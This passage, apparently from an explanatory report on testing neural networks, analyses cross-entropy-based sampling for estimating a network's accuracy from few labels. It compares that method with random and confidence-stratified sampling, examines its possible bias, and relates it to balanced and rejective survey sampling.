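A sample of 100 takes 14 rounds, in which the tester scores 4,200 groups, a tiny fraction of the roughly 8 × 10^17 groups of five that 10,000 images allow. But the best of 300 random groups ranks on average in about the top 0.3%, so scoring 300 groups per round is enough to get most of the possible improvement.

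The random start matters most when the budget is small. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues tested samples of 35 to 180 inputs, 30 of which came from the random start. In the smallest sample, CES therefore selects only five inputs, which makes it similar to simple random sampling. The random start makes up 30% of a sample of 100 and 17% of a sample of 180.

Using more sections also has a drawback. It matches each neuron's values more finely, but leaves more sections empty when the sample is small. When K is 20, a sample of 100 inputs averages five per section. Li and colleagues describe 20 as a reasonable number for samples of tens to a few hundred inputs, though not necessarily the best one. They kept all these settings fixed across their experiments, except for very small datasets.

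Guerriero and colleagues classify CES as a method that gives inputs unequal chances of selection and samples with replacement, so a tester can draw the same input twice. It is unclear from the published steps whether a new group may include inputs already in the sample. With 10,000 images, repeats are rare even if they are allowed, but they would be common when choosing 30 images out of 100.

CES chooses its starting inputs and candidate groups at random, so two runs on the same network give different samples and estimates. Chen and colleagues count this as a weakness of CES, along with the difficulty of explaining why a particular input was selected. A hospital can make the selection repeatable by recording the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, but this does not make the estimate more accurate.

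### The estimate

Once the sampled inputs are labelled, the estimated accuracy is the number of right answers divided by n, as in simple random sampling. Li and colleagues derive this from the share of right answers among the sampled inputs in each combination of sections. They weight each share by P_T, the combination's share of the sample, and add up the results. The number of sampled inputs in each combination cancels, which leaves the plain average.

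A stratified estimate would weight each combination by its share of the dataset, P_S. Li and colleagues use P_T instead because the two are equal when the joint cross-entropy is at its minimum. The sample can't cover most combinations, so that minimum can't be reached in practice. They still call the estimate unbiased, which is open to dispute.

### One round by hand

Take a single neuron with three sections that hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the dataset. To keep the numbers small, say the sample has five images so far, four in section 1, one in section 2 and none in section 3. The tester compares two groups of five. Group A has two images in section 1, two in section 2 and one in section 3. Adding it brings the sample to 6, 3 and 1 images, which matches the dataset exactly. Its cross-entropy is

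−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.898 nats, after rounding.

Group B has three images in section 1, one in section 2 and one in section 3, which brings the sample to 7, 2 and 1. Now the cross-entropy is

−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.214 + 0.483 + 0.230 = 0.927 nats.

Group A has the lower value, so the tester adds it to the sample.

A second neuron could reverse the choice. Suppose it has two sections, each with half of the dataset. Adding group A would put 80% of the sample in one section and 20% in the other, giving a cross-entropy of 0.916. Adding group B would put 50% in each, giving a cross-entropy of 0.693. The average over both neurons is 0.907 for group A and 0.810 for group B, so the tester would add group B even though it fits the first neuron less well. In a real network, the average runs over all the neurons in the layer,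 and the chosen group is usually a compromise among them.

The same absolute error also raises the cross-entropy more in a rare section than in a common one. If the sample has 5 percentage points too many inputs in the first neuron's section 2 and 5 too few in section 1, which holds 60% of the dataset, the cross-entropy is 0.006 above its minimum. If the shortfall is instead in section 3, which holds only 10%, the cross-entropy is 0.023 above the minimum, almost four times as much. CES therefore tends to keep unusual internal values in the sample at roughly their proportion in the dataset, which is useful if the network fails more often on inputs that produce them.

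### When a section is empty

Suppose a third group, C, has two images in section 1 and three in section 2. Adding it would give the sample 6, 4 and 0 images in sections 1, 2 and 3. Section 3 contains 10% of the dataset but would contain none of the sample, so its term would be −0.1 × log 0, which is infinite. The tester would reject group C however well it fitted every other neuron.

Such gaps are common. A section that holds 1% of a large dataset is absent from 74% of random starting samples of 30 images, and from 37% of random samples of 100. With 20 sections for each of many neurons, at least one gap is almost certain at the start. All 300 groups then tie at infinity, so the formula can't rank them, unless one group of five images happens to fill every gap.

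Any working program therefore needs a rule for empty sections. Li and colleagues do not give one in their paper, but they published their code on GitHub as DNNOpAcc. Chen and colleagues ran that code in their comparison, so they did not have to choose a new rule. Anyone who implements the method from the paper alone has to choose one, and the choice can change which inputs are sampled.

Skipping empty sections would lead the tester to favour samples with gaps, because group C would then score 0.581, lower than the perfect match of group A. Replacing the zero with a small number avoids this, but the score then depends on the number chosen. Group C scores 1.27 with 0.001 and 2.65 with one in a billion. The smaller the number, the more the tester prioritises filling empty sections, starting with those that hold the largest share of the dataset, over balancing the sections that the sample already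 reaches.

### Very small datasets

Li and colleagues reduced the random start from 30 inputs to five for operational datasets of only 100 and 300 inputs, from which they chose 30 and 50 respectively. With the usual start, a sample of 30 would have been entirely random, leaving no inputs for CES to select.

They also reversed the KL divergence. For a fixed dataset, minimizing the cross-entropy is the same as minimizing

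D(P_S, P_T) = sum over j of P_S(j) × log(P_S(j) / P_T(j)),

because the two differ only by the entropy of P_S. For the small datasets, they minimized this instead:

D(P_T, P_S) = sum over j of P_T(j) × log(P_T(j) / P_S(j)).

The only reason they give is better numerical precision. The benefit is clear from the formula, which always gives a finite result. A section that the sample misses has P_T = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, since x × log x goes to zero as x does. Division by zero can't occur because every sampled input belongs to the dataset, so P_S is above zero wherever P_T is.

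| Group added | Sample shares | Cross-entropy | D(P_S, P_T) | D(P_T, P_S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.898 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.927 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| C | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.115 |

Both directions rank the three groups in the same order, but a gap raises the reversed divergence only moderately. If a sample misses a section with 1% of the dataset and matches the rest in proportion, its reversed divergence is only 0.01. This suits a dataset of 100 inputs, where a section may contain a single input that a random sample of 30 would miss 70% of the time. But a sample from a large dataset has gaps too, especially just after the random start, so dataset size alone doesn't explain why Li and colleagues kept the original direction everywhere else.

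### When the objective becomes coverage

The link that Li and colleagues draw between CES and structural coverage follows from the formula. Suppose every part is equally common, so that P_S equals the same constant c for every section or combination. The cross-entropy is then

H(P_S, P_T) = −c × sum over j of log P_T(j).

Minimizing it means maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the shares P_T(j), which is the logarithm of their product. The shares add to 1, so the product is largest when they are all equal. The best sample therefore has the same number of inputs in every section.

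The match with coverage is close but not exact. If three sections are equally common, a sample of nine images with three in each section has a cross-entropy of 1.10, and one with 5, 3 and 1 images has 1.29. Both samples have 100% coverage because they reach all three sections, but CES distinguishes between them by how even they are. Coverage is higher for a sample that misses one section than for one that misses two, but the cross-entropy is infinite for both.

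Real datasets are seldom uniform, so coverage and CES differ as guides to accuracy. The neuron in the earlier example has shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the network is right on 95%, 90% and 50% of the images in the three sections, its true accuracy is 89%. A sample with equal numbers from each section has full coverage, but its expected accuracy is only 78%, because the rare and difficult section makes up a third of it. Its cross-entropy is 1.10, well above the 0.90 of a sample with the right shares, so a tester using CES would avoid it.

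### Running time

Choosing the inputs takes a modest amount of extra computing. Li and colleagues chose 100 inputs in 8 seconds for LeNet-5, the small digit-reading network, and in 21 seconds for a network that predicts steering angles. VGG-19, a much larger network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, took seven minutes. They ran the two smaller networks on a laptop and VGG-19 on a server with 20 processor cores and two graphics cards, so the amounts of computing probably differ more than the times do.

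Chen and colleagues later timed the released code on 24 pairs of networks and datasets, this time choosing 180 inputs. Half of the runs took about three seconds or less. The average was 2.7 minutes, mainly because two large photograph classifiers took 36 and 23 minutes. Simple random sampling always took less than a hundredth of a second. For the hospital, where one label may require a biopsy, even 36 minutes of computing is worthwhile if it saves a few labels.

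Scoring the candidate groups takes most of the computation, so the running time grows with the number of neurons in the last hidden layer, the number of sections and the number of groups. VGG-19 has 4,096 neurons in that layer. With 20 sections per neuron and 4,200 candidate groups, choosing 100 inputs requires computing up to 344 million terms of the cross-entropy sum. The size of the operational dataset matters less, because the network processes each input only once and the tester can reuse the stored values in every round.

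## The 2019 experiments: CES, random sampling and stratifying by confidence

CES is worth its extra computation only if its estimates are closer to the true accuracy than those from random sampling. Li and colleagues tested this in 20 experiments. They used public labelled datasets, so they could compare every estimate with the true accuracy.

### The networks and the shifts

The experiments tested three LeNet networks of 52 to 268 neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They also tested two networks that predict steering angles, Dave-orig and Dave-drop, on 5,614 images from a car's camera, taken from a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. Two larger networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, were tested on 50,000 ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. These 2019 results come from small or old networks. LeNet dates from 1998, VGG from 2014, ResNet from 2015 and the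 steering networks from 2016.

Seven experiments used test data that resembled the training data. In nine others, Li and colleagues deliberately created a mismatch. For MNIST, they swapped the labels of two digits in the training data, so that the network learned to mistake each for the other. One version swapped 8 with 0, another 7 with 1, and a third 9 with 3. For the driving images, they covered small parts of the picture or changed the light, two alterations taken from DeepXplore. For ImageNet, they lowered the resolution of the photographs to imitate a worse camera. The last four experiments used very small operational datasets.

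In each of the 16 experiments on full datasets, they took samples of 35 to 180 inputs, in steps of 5, and repeated the selection 50 times at each size. At each size, they averaged the squared distances of the 50 estimates from the true accuracy. The published relative efficiency is the mean over all 30 sizes.

These averages are mean squared errors, because they are computed from distances to the true accuracy, so the measured gain already includes the effect of any bias that CES may have. Li and colleagues call them variances because they consider all their estimators unbiased.

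With 50 repetitions, the ratio at any one sample size is typically off by more than 25%. Averaging over 30 sample sizes reduces this error to about 5% if the selections were independent. The difference between 0.588 and 0.592 is therefore within the error, but the difference between 0.38 and 0.71 is well outside it.

### How many labels CES saved

| Network | Relative efficiency of CES, matching data | With a mismatch |
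|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 0.588 | not tested |
| LeNet-4 | 0.655 | not tested |
| LeNet-5 | 0.708 | 0.499 (8 and 0 swapped), 0.380 (7 and 1), 0.478 (9 and 3) |
| Dave-orig | 0.592 | 0.426 (parts covered), 0.375 (light changed) |
| Dave-drop | 0.588 | 0.526 (parts covered), 0.481 (light changed) |
| VGG-19 | 0.567 | 0.470 (low resolution) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.471 | 0.436 (low resolution) |

CES beat random sampling in all 16 experiments. The average relative efficiency was just over 0.5, so CES needed about half as many labels for the same precision. The benefit is smaller for a fixed number of labels, since halving the mean squared error reduces the typical error by only about 30%. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues found that the relative efficiency stayed fairly stable for samples of up to 2,500 inputs.

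With 180 labels, the typical error on ImageNet was a little over 2 percentage points. ResNet-50 is right on 75.9% of the photographs, so random sampling has a standard error of √(0.759 × 0.241 / 180), or 3.2 points. The number of classes doesn't enter this calculation, though Li and colleagues find the result impressive for a task with 1,000 classes. A two-class model with the same accuracy would have the same standard error.

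The gain was smallest for LeNet-5 on ordinary digits, where the network is 98.7% accurate and CES saved about 30% of the labels. With 100 labels, CES reduces the standard error from about 1.1 percentage points to just under 1. Li and colleagues don't regard this as a problem, because a tester could switch to stratifying by confidence when accuracy is very high. But the tester would first have to know that the network is accurate on the new data, which is what the test is supposed to establish.

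Every network tested both with and without a mismatch gained more from CES when there was one. This is encouraging, since a mismatch is the reason for testing, but the swapped labels make accuracy unusually easy to estimate. Accuracy on these networks fell to between 77% and 80%. Two digits make up about a fifth of the images, so the networks must have got nearly all images of the swapped digits wrong and nearly all the others right. A sample with the right share of each predicted digit would therefore give almost exactly the right accuracy.

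A tester could exploit this without the hidden layer. Suppose the network is right on 1% of the images it assigns to the two swapped digits and on 99% of the rest. Stratifying by predicted digit, with labels allocated in proportion to stratum size, would give a relative efficiency of about 0.06, far better than CES achieved. Failures at a new hospital are unlikely to be confined so neatly to a few predicted classes. The driving and ImageNet results are better evidence for CES on this point, though those alterations are artificial too.

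### Choosing from 100 or 300 inputs

Li and colleagues tested the adjusted version of CES on small datasets, like the few hundred scans a small clinic might have, by using it to choose 30 inputs from 100 and 50 from 300. They repeated each experiment with 30 different random datasets.

For the digit network trained with 8 and 0 swapped, the relative efficiency averaged 0.443 with 100 inputs and 0.375 with 300. For Dave-orig on partly covered driving images, it averaged 0.594 with 100 inputs and 0.549 with 300. The results varied considerably between datasets, and on the least favourable set of 100 driving images the relative efficiency was 0.946, almost no gain. The published maximum for the sets of 100 digits is 0.103, which must be a misprint because it is lower than the average. A value of 1.03 would fit the remark by Li and colleagues that CES did better in "almost all cases".

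Part of the gain on these small sets may come from a weak baseline. Li and colleagues define random sampling as independent draws, which allow repeats. Sampling without repeats multiplies the variance by 0.71 when choosing 30 inputs from 100, and by 0.84 when choosing 50 from 300. If their baseline did allow repeats, the relative efficiency of CES against random sampling without repeats would be 0.63 and 0.45 for the digits, and 0.84 and 0.66 for the driving images. On the full datasets, this correction is at most about 3%.

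Even with CES, 30 labels don't go far. For the digit network, the typical error would be 4 to 5 points.

### Confidence-based stratified sampling

Li and colleagues compared CES with confidence-based stratified sampling (CSS). In CSS, the tester divides the operational dataset into three strata by the network's confidence: the 80% of inputs with the highest confidence, the next 10%, and the lowest 10%. The first stratum gets 20% of the labels, and the other two get 40% each. The estimate weights each stratum's accuracy by its share of the dataset, so it stays unbiased.

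Kumar and Raj had studied stratifying by confidence three years earlier, using several ways of forming strata and dividing the labels. Li and colleagues chose their strata and percentages through pilot experiments, assuming that accuracy varies more among low-confidence inputs.

If the hospital has 10,000 images and 100 labels, CSS assigns 20 labels to the 8,000 most confident images and 40 to each of the two groups of 1,000 doubtful ones. A doubtful image is therefore 16 times as likely to be labelled as a confident one.

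This worked well on the three LeNet networks with normal training data. CSS had a relative efficiency of 0.379 on LeNet-1, 0.372 on LeNet-4 and 0.198 on LeNet-5, better than CES on all three. On the networks trained with swapped labels, its relative efficiency was 3.263, 3.836 and 2.919, so it was about three times worse than random sampling. With 100 labels and the digits 8 and 0 swapped, the standard error was 4.0 points for random sampling, 2.9 for CES and 7.3 for CSS. CSS could not be used on the steering networks because they have no confidence values.

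### Why CSS failed

Li and colleagues blame the confidence values, which can't be trusted when a network predicts poorly on new data. This explains why CSS lost its advantage over random sampling, but not why it became so much worse. The variance formula for stratified sampling explains the rest, though Li and colleagues don't do this calculation.

Suppose confidence says nothing about correctness, so that all three strata have the same accuracy and the same internal variance s². The variance of the CSS estimate is then

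(s² / n) × (0.8² / 0.2 + 0.1² / 0.4 + 0.1² / 0.4) = (s² / n) × (3.2 + 0.025 + 0.025) = 3.25 × s² / n.

Random sampling has a variance of s²/n, so the relative efficiency of CSS is 3.25. The three measured values average 3.34, close to this prediction. Nearly all of the variance comes from the first stratum, where a fifth of the labels represent four fifths of the dataset. In the hospital's sample of 100, one wrong answer lowers the estimated accuracy by 4 points on a high-confidence image and by a quarter of a point on a low-confidence one.

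The relative efficiency can exceed 3.25 if failures are more common among images the network classifies with high confidence than among the rest. This is plausible for swapped labels, because a network can learn to predict a wrong label as confidently as a right one. But even if every failure were in the first stratum, the network with 7 and 1 swapped would reach only about 3.7, so chance probably accounts for part of its 3.836.

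The fixed allocation therefore caused the harm. With proportional allocation, which gives the strata 80%, 10% and 10% of the labels, the sum in the formula would have been exactly 1, the same as for random sampling. Li and colleagues call this allocation safe but possibly not optimal, and they report no results for it.

Kumar and Raj had already encountered a similar problem when they gave every stratum the same number of labels, whatever its size. On a large collection of news texts, this reduced the labels needed for an error of one percentage point from 284 to 118. On the epsilon dataset, it gave a higher variance than random sampling for every way of forming strata except dividing the data into strata of equal size, which makes equal allocation the same as proportional allocation.

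### What proportional allocation would have cost

Proportional allocation would also have removed most of the gain on the accurate networks. The table shows the relative efficiency of three ways to divide the labels, calculated from the same variance formula for a network that fails on 130 of 10,000 images, which gives LeNet-5's accuracy of 98.7%. The middle column is a compromise that Li and colleagues did not test.

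| Where the 130 failures are (high / middle / low confidence) | Labels 20 / 40 / 40% (CSS) | Labels 50 / 25 / 25% | Labels 80 / 10 / 10% (proportional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 / 120 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 8 / 10 / 112 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| 104 / 13 / 13 (confidence is useless) | 3.25 | 1.36 | 1.00 |

In the first row, CSS comes close to the 0.198 measured on LeNet-5, while proportional allocation hardly improves on random sampling. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also found no improvement on MNIST when they stratified this way. The gain from CSS is fragile. In the second row, moving eight failures into the group of 8,000 confident images doubles the variance of CSS, even though confidence still identifies most failures.

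Giving half of the labels to the confident stratum looks better than either extreme. It keeps much of the gain when confidence is reliable. When confidence is useless, it increases the variance by only 36% instead of more than tripling it, so it is much less risky for a hospital that doesn't know how well the network suits its patients.

CES still compares well with the proportional version. On the networks with swapped labels, CES had a relative efficiency of 0.38 to 0.50, while proportional allocation would have had about 1 if confidence was useless. On LeNet-5 with normal training data, CES had 0.71, compared with a calculated value of roughly 0.90 for proportional allocation. The experiments support CES over both versions on mismatched data, but the large gap between CES and CSS comes mostly from one poor choice of percentages.

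A tester would probably notice CSS failing. With 8 and 0 swapped, the network would misclassify about four of the 20 confident images in a sample of 100, whereas a well-fitted network would get nearly all of them right. The estimate would still be correct on average, and its standard error, calculated from the same labels, would be visibly large. The hospital could then spend any remaining budget on confident images, but only if it ordered the labels in at least two batches.

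The same danger exists with unaltered photographs. Fogliato and colleagues tested CLIP on ImageNet-A, a set of pictures chosen because they fool classifiers. Stratifying by CLIP's own confidence with proportional allocation gave a relative efficiency of 0.95. When they also used that confidence to decide how many labels each stratum got, the figure rose to 1.38. It fell to 0.50 when they took the confidence from a larger CLIP model and calibrated it first, but the calibration used labels for half the dataset, far more than a tester limited to 100 labels would have.

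## Is cross-entropy-based sampling unbiased?

Li and colleagues' argument that CES is unbiased relies on conditions that the algorithm doesn't meet, and failure counts from a later study suggest that CES can overstate accuracy by several percentage points. Any bias in the 2019 experiments was too small to cancel CES's advantage, but those experiments mostly used samples of up to 180 inputs, and a bias that does little harm at 100 labels can dominate the error at 1,000.

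### The argument

The argument starts from a rule of probability: an overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. Let z stand for one combination of sections, with one section for each neuron, and let acc(z) be the network's accuracy on the inputs in that combination. Then

acc = sum over z of P_S(z) × acc(z).

The CES estimate has the same form:

estimate = sum over z of P_T(z) × (share of right answers among the sampled inputs in z).

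The joint cross-entropy is lowest when P_T(z) equals P_S(z) for every combination z. If the tester reaches that minimum and gives every input within a combination the same chance of selection, the network is right on a fraction acc(z) of the sampled inputs in z on average, so the expected value of the estimate is acc. The estimate then simplifies to the plain average of the labelled results, so that average is unbiased under these conditions.

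This reasoning is sound and amounts to stratified sampling with proportional allocation, where each combination is a stratum. The problem is that Li and colleagues apply its conclusion to the samples their algorithm actually produces.

### An exact match is out of reach

In practice a small sample misses most of the combinations, so P_T doesn't equal P_S. This alone doesn't make CES biased. Simple random samples don't match the dataset exactly either, but their errors cancel over many selections because each combination is over-represented as much as it is under-represented. Whether CES is biased depends on whether its mismatches also cancel.

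They need not, even when the sample matches every single neuron perfectly. Suppose a dataset has eight images and the layer has two neurons, each either high or low:

| Neuron values | Images | Network's answers | Chance of selection for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 3 | right | 0.3 |
| First high, second low | 1 | wrong | 0.1 |
| First low, second high | 1 | wrong | 0.1 |
| Both low | 3 | right | 0.3 |

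Each neuron is high for half of the images. The tester may label two, and the best pairs contain one high and one low value for each neuron. Nine of the ten such pairs combine an image for which both neurons are high with one for which both are low, and the tenth consists of the two mixed images. All ten have the same average cross-entropy, so the tester picks one at random. The estimate is 100% for each of the first nine pairs and 0% for the tenth, so it averages 90%, while the true accuracy is 75%.

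If all the images were equally likely to be selected, each would have a selection probability of 0.25. The two mixed images each have a probability of only 0.1, because each fits only with the other. The neurons in this example are correlated, which CES's independence assumption rules out.

CES meets the requirement that images in the same combination have equal chances of being selected. It uses only an image's sections, so two images in the same section on every neuron are interchangeable. This guarantee matters little in practice, though, because with hundreds or thousands of neurons, most images are probably alone in their combination, and the algorithm may treat each of them differently.

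### A formula for the bias

Let π_i be the inclusion probability of input i. In a sample of n inputs without repeats, these probabilities add up to n, so their average is n/N. Input i contributes h_i to the sum of right answers with probability π_i, so the plain average has the expected value

(1/n) × sum over i of π_i × h_i.

Subtracting the true accuracy gives the bias. The covariance between π and h over the dataset is the average of π_i × h_i minus the product of the two averages, (n/N) × acc. Multiplying it by N/n gives exactly the same difference, so

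bias = (N/n) × Cov(π, h).

Unequal chances of selection therefore bias the plain average only if the inputs that the network gets right are more or less likely to enter the sample than those it gets wrong. Guerriero and colleagues accept the plain average for CES even though they class it as a method with unequal chances. The average is unbiased only if the covariance is zero, and nothing in the algorithm ensures that.

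An equivalent form is easier to use. If r is the average inclusion probability of the failures divided by n/N, then

bias = failure rate × (1 − r).

If a network fails on 10% of the hospital's images and the selection picks failures 20% less often than it should (r = 0.8), the estimated accuracy is 92% on average instead of the true 90%.

### Six inputs

A smaller case, with six inputs and one neuron, shows how CES can be wrong every time. Five inputs fall in one section, and the network gets them right. The sixth is alone in another section, and the network gets it wrong, so the true accuracy is 83%. The budget is two labels.

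If both sampled inputs come from the large section, the other section is empty and the cross-entropy is infinite. A sample with one input from each section has a cross-entropy of 0.69, so CES always selects the lone input, and the estimate is always 50%. The lone input has an inclusion probability of 1 and each of the others has 0.2, so the covariance is −1/9. Multiplying by N/n = 3 gives a bias of −33 points, which matches the difference between the estimate and the true accuracy.

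Simple random sampling includes the lone input in a third of its samples. It estimates 50% accuracy from those and 100% from the rest, which averages 83%. Its typical error of 24 points is large, but smaller than the 33 points of CES. A tester who repeated CES to see how much the estimate varied would get the same estimate every time.

The reversed KL divergence, which CES uses for very small datasets, also produces a large bias here, but in the opposite direction. It is 0.18 for two inputs from the large section and 0.29 for one from each section, so the tester would always leave out the lone input and estimate an accuracy of 100%.

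With 100 labels instead of two, one forced input moves the estimate by at most one percentage point. But a real layer has many neurons with rare sections, and their effects can add up.

### Failure counts from a later study

Guerriero and colleagues compared CES with seven other sampling methods, and their published figures can be used to check for bias on real networks. For each dataset, they report each network's true accuracy and the number of failures in the samples, averaged over 30 selections on each of three networks. A plain average is unbiased only if the samples contain failures at the true rate on average, so the bias can be calculated from these two figures, although Guerriero and colleagues don't calculate it.

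On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the three networks classified 66.3%, 57.4% and 58.8% of the inputs correctly. Their average failure rate is therefore 39.2%, so a sample of 200 inputs should contain 78.3 failures. The table gives the same calculation for all three datasets. A positive bias means that CES overstated the accuracy.

| Dataset | Labels | Failures expected | Found by CES | Found by random sampling | Bias of CES (points) |
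|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 | −0.4 |
| MNIST | 200 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 14.6 | −0.6 |
| MNIST | 800 | 57.6 | 61.5 | 58.6 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 13.8 | −0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 56.3 | 55.8 | 57.3 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 800 | 225.1 | 216.5 | 227.6 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 19.6 | 19.7 | 20.8 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 78.0 | +4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 800 | 313.3 | 270.5 | 315.0 | +5.4 |

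On CIFAR-100 with 800 labels, CES picked failures about 14% less often than it should have. This bias is too large to be due to chance, since an average over 90 random samples would typically be off by 0.4 points at 200 labels and 0.2 points at 800. The smaller biases at 800 labels on CIFAR-10 and MNIST are also several times what chance would produce.

The figures for 50 labels are less reliable. With random sampling, the average number of failures on CIFAR-100 was 20.8 instead of the expected 19.6, a gap more than three times the expected deviation for such an average. At 200 and 800 labels, the results were close to the expected counts, so the published accuracies seem to fit the sampled data.

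How much the bias matters to a tester depends on its size relative to the standard error of random sampling. On CIFAR-100, that standard error is 3.4 points at 200 labels and 1.7 at 800. At 200 labels, CES's bias of 4.0 points would give it a relative efficiency of at least 1.3 even if its variance were zero. At 800 labels the figure is nearly 10, so random sampling would match CES with about 80 labels. The half-point bias on MNIST is much less serious, because random sampling has a standard error of 0.9 points there even with 800 labels.

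The errors that Guerriero and colleagues measured are consistent with this. An unbiased method should be most accurate with the largest budget, but on CIFAR-100, CES had its lowest RMSE at 800 labels for only one of the three networks. For the other two, it did best at 100 and 200 labels, and for one of these its estimates were more accurate with 50 labels than with 800.

### Possible causes

Nobody has established why this happened. One likely factor is that the random inputs CES starts with make up a smaller share of the sample as it grows. If the comparison kept the original setting of 30 random inputs, CES itself chose 40% of a sample of 50, 85% of a sample of 200 and 96% of a sample of 800. Compared with random sampling in the same study, CES overstated accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.2, 3.8 and 5.6 points at these sizes. These gaps are roughly what we would expect if the network's error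 rate were about 5 points lower on the inputs CES chose than on random ones at every sample size, and the random start diluted the effect.

This does not explain why the chosen inputs failed less often. CES may select too many inputs that activate some neuron unusually strongly. The sections have equal width, so a neuron's highest section can be nearly empty. Suppose it contains 10 of the 15,000 CIFAR-100 inputs. A random sample of 200 would include 0.13 of them on average, but including one removes an infinite or very large term from the cross-entropy that CES minimizes. With one included, the section has 7.5 times its proper share of the sample. If strong activations tend to produce high class scores and correct answers, the accuracy estimate will be too high.

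For any one section, this excess should shrink as the sample grows, since one input in 800 is only about twice the proper share. But small samples also give CES few opportunities to pick rare inputs. In each round it scores 300 groups of five, so a given input out of 15,000 appears in about one round in ten. The input has a 33% chance of appearing during the four rounds needed for a sample of 50, and a 97% chance during the 34 rounds needed for a sample of 200. Over-selection of rare inputs could therefore increase at first and then decline as the sample grows.

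The opposite sign on MNIST may arise because unusual activations there come from badly written digits, which the network often misclassifies, so it is not a decisive objection. But the change of sign means that a tester can't correct CES by subtracting a fixed amount.

### Is the implementation to blame?

The bias might also come from how the later study ran CES. Guerriero and colleagues inspected the code extensively but acknowledge that they can't rule out defects in the algorithms they tested. According to their replication instructions, they ran their own cross-entropy scripts in the original CES repository, and these scripts may handle empty sections differently from the original ones.

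They also set the layer separately for each network, using the second layer from the end for four of the nine classifiers and the fourth from the end for the other five. The fourth from the end can still be the last hidden layer, because software libraries often count operations without neurons of their own as layers. If it was an earlier layer in some cases, the results would be weaker evidence about CES as its inventors described it.

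The original experiments are evidence against a large bias in general. VGG-19 classified 63.3% of the low-resolution ImageNet photographs correctly, about the same accuracy as the CIFAR-100 networks. Its relative efficiency of 0.47 corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points at 180 labels. Since this error includes the bias, the bias can't have been as high as 4 points.

Li and colleagues reported that efficiency stayed stable for larger samples, which supports the same conclusion. For a network with 90% accuracy, random sampling has a standard error of 0.6 points at 2,500 labels, so a relative efficiency of 0.5 would limit the bias to at most 0.4 points. Even a constant bias of half a point, like the one on MNIST in the later study, would have visibly reduced the efficiency.

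The two sets of results are compatible if the bias depends on the network and the data. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained on only 40,000 images and are far weaker than the best classifiers, so their hidden layers may be unusual. Rerunning the released CES code on the same networks, with the same layers, would show whether differences between the scripts explain the differing results. Until someone does this, the counts are strong evidence that the later study's version of CES was biased, but weaker evidence about the method itself. Either way, the formula does not guarantee that CES is unbiased.

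### Balanced sampling

Survey statisticians have long selected samples that resemble the population in known respects, and they have worked out when this preserves unbiasedness. Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, warn against treating a sample as a miniature copy of the population. An unbiased estimate requires only that every unit has some chance of selection and that the tester reweights the results. For accuracy, the reweighted estimate is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator,

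estimate = (1/N) × sum over the sampled inputs of h_i / π_i.

For the six inputs above, CES still always labels the lone input and one of the other five, but the estimator now divides each correct prediction by its input's chance of being selected. The network gets the lone input wrong, so that input adds nothing. It gets the other input right, which adds 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is 5/6, or 83%, which is the true accuracy.

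In balanced sampling, the tester first sets the inclusion probabilities, then restricts the selection to samples whose reweighted totals for some chosen auxiliary variables, such as the values of a few neurons, agree with the totals for the whole dataset. Deville and Tillé introduced a practical way to do this, the cube method, in 2004.

The cube method represents a sample as a list of N numbers, with 1 for each selected input and 0 for each other input. It starts with the prescribed inclusion probabilities, say 0.01 for every input, and changes them in random steps until they become 0 or 1. Each step leaves the balanced totals unchanged. The random changes to each number average zero, so an input that starts at 0.01 has exactly a 1% chance of being selected.

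At the end, some numbers may still lie between 0 and 1. *Exact balanced random imputation for sample survey data* (2016) states that there are at most as many of these as there are balancing variables. A final stage sets them to 0 or 1, which makes the balance approximate. The limit seriously restricts any attempt to imitate CES. Ten neurons with 20 sections each would need about 200 variables, more than the hospital's 100 labels. The hospital would have to balance on a few summaries of the hidden layer instead, such as the average values of several neurons.

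If the six inputs are equally likely to be chosen, the lone input must enter exactly a third of the samples, so the other two thirds must miss its section. CES avoids such samples because each one is a poor match, but the average is right only if they occur.

### Rejecting bad samples

A simpler approach is to draw random samples until one matches the population well enough. Statisticians call this rejective sampling, and Fuller analysed it in *Some design properties of a rejective sampling procedure*. The eight-image example above is a case of it, because picking at random among the ten matching pairs is the same as drawing random pairs until one matches. Every pair is equally likely to be drawn, but discarding those that don't match makes the images' inclusion probabilities unequal.

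Medical and social researchers use a similar technique, called rerandomization, to divide people between a treatment and a control group. They repeat the random division until the groups are similar in age, health and other known characteristics. *Rejective Sampling, Rerandomization and Regression Adjustment in Survey Experiments* (2021) combines the two techniques. Morgan and Rubin proved in *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments* (2012) that the usual estimate of a treatment's effect remains unbiased if the groups have the same size and the test for similarity gives the same result when the groups are exchanged. Each person then has a 50% chance of being in either group.

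Morgan and Rubin's counterexample shows that the estimate can otherwise be biased. Three people have the values 0, 1 and 2 on some characteristic, and the researcher accepts only divisions into two groups with the same average. The person with the value 1 must then be alone in one group, and the other two people form the second group. For the outcomes that Morgan and Rubin chose, the estimated effect is always 1/2, but the true average effect is 1/3.

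Test selection also divides a dataset into two groups, the labelled inputs and the rest. These groups are equal in size only if the tester labels half the dataset, so the theorem doesn't cover a small labelling budget. CES would also fail the other condition, because exchanging the groups can change the verdict. The cross-entropy is infinite if the sample contains no inputs from a section, but rises only moderately if it contains all of a section's inputs.

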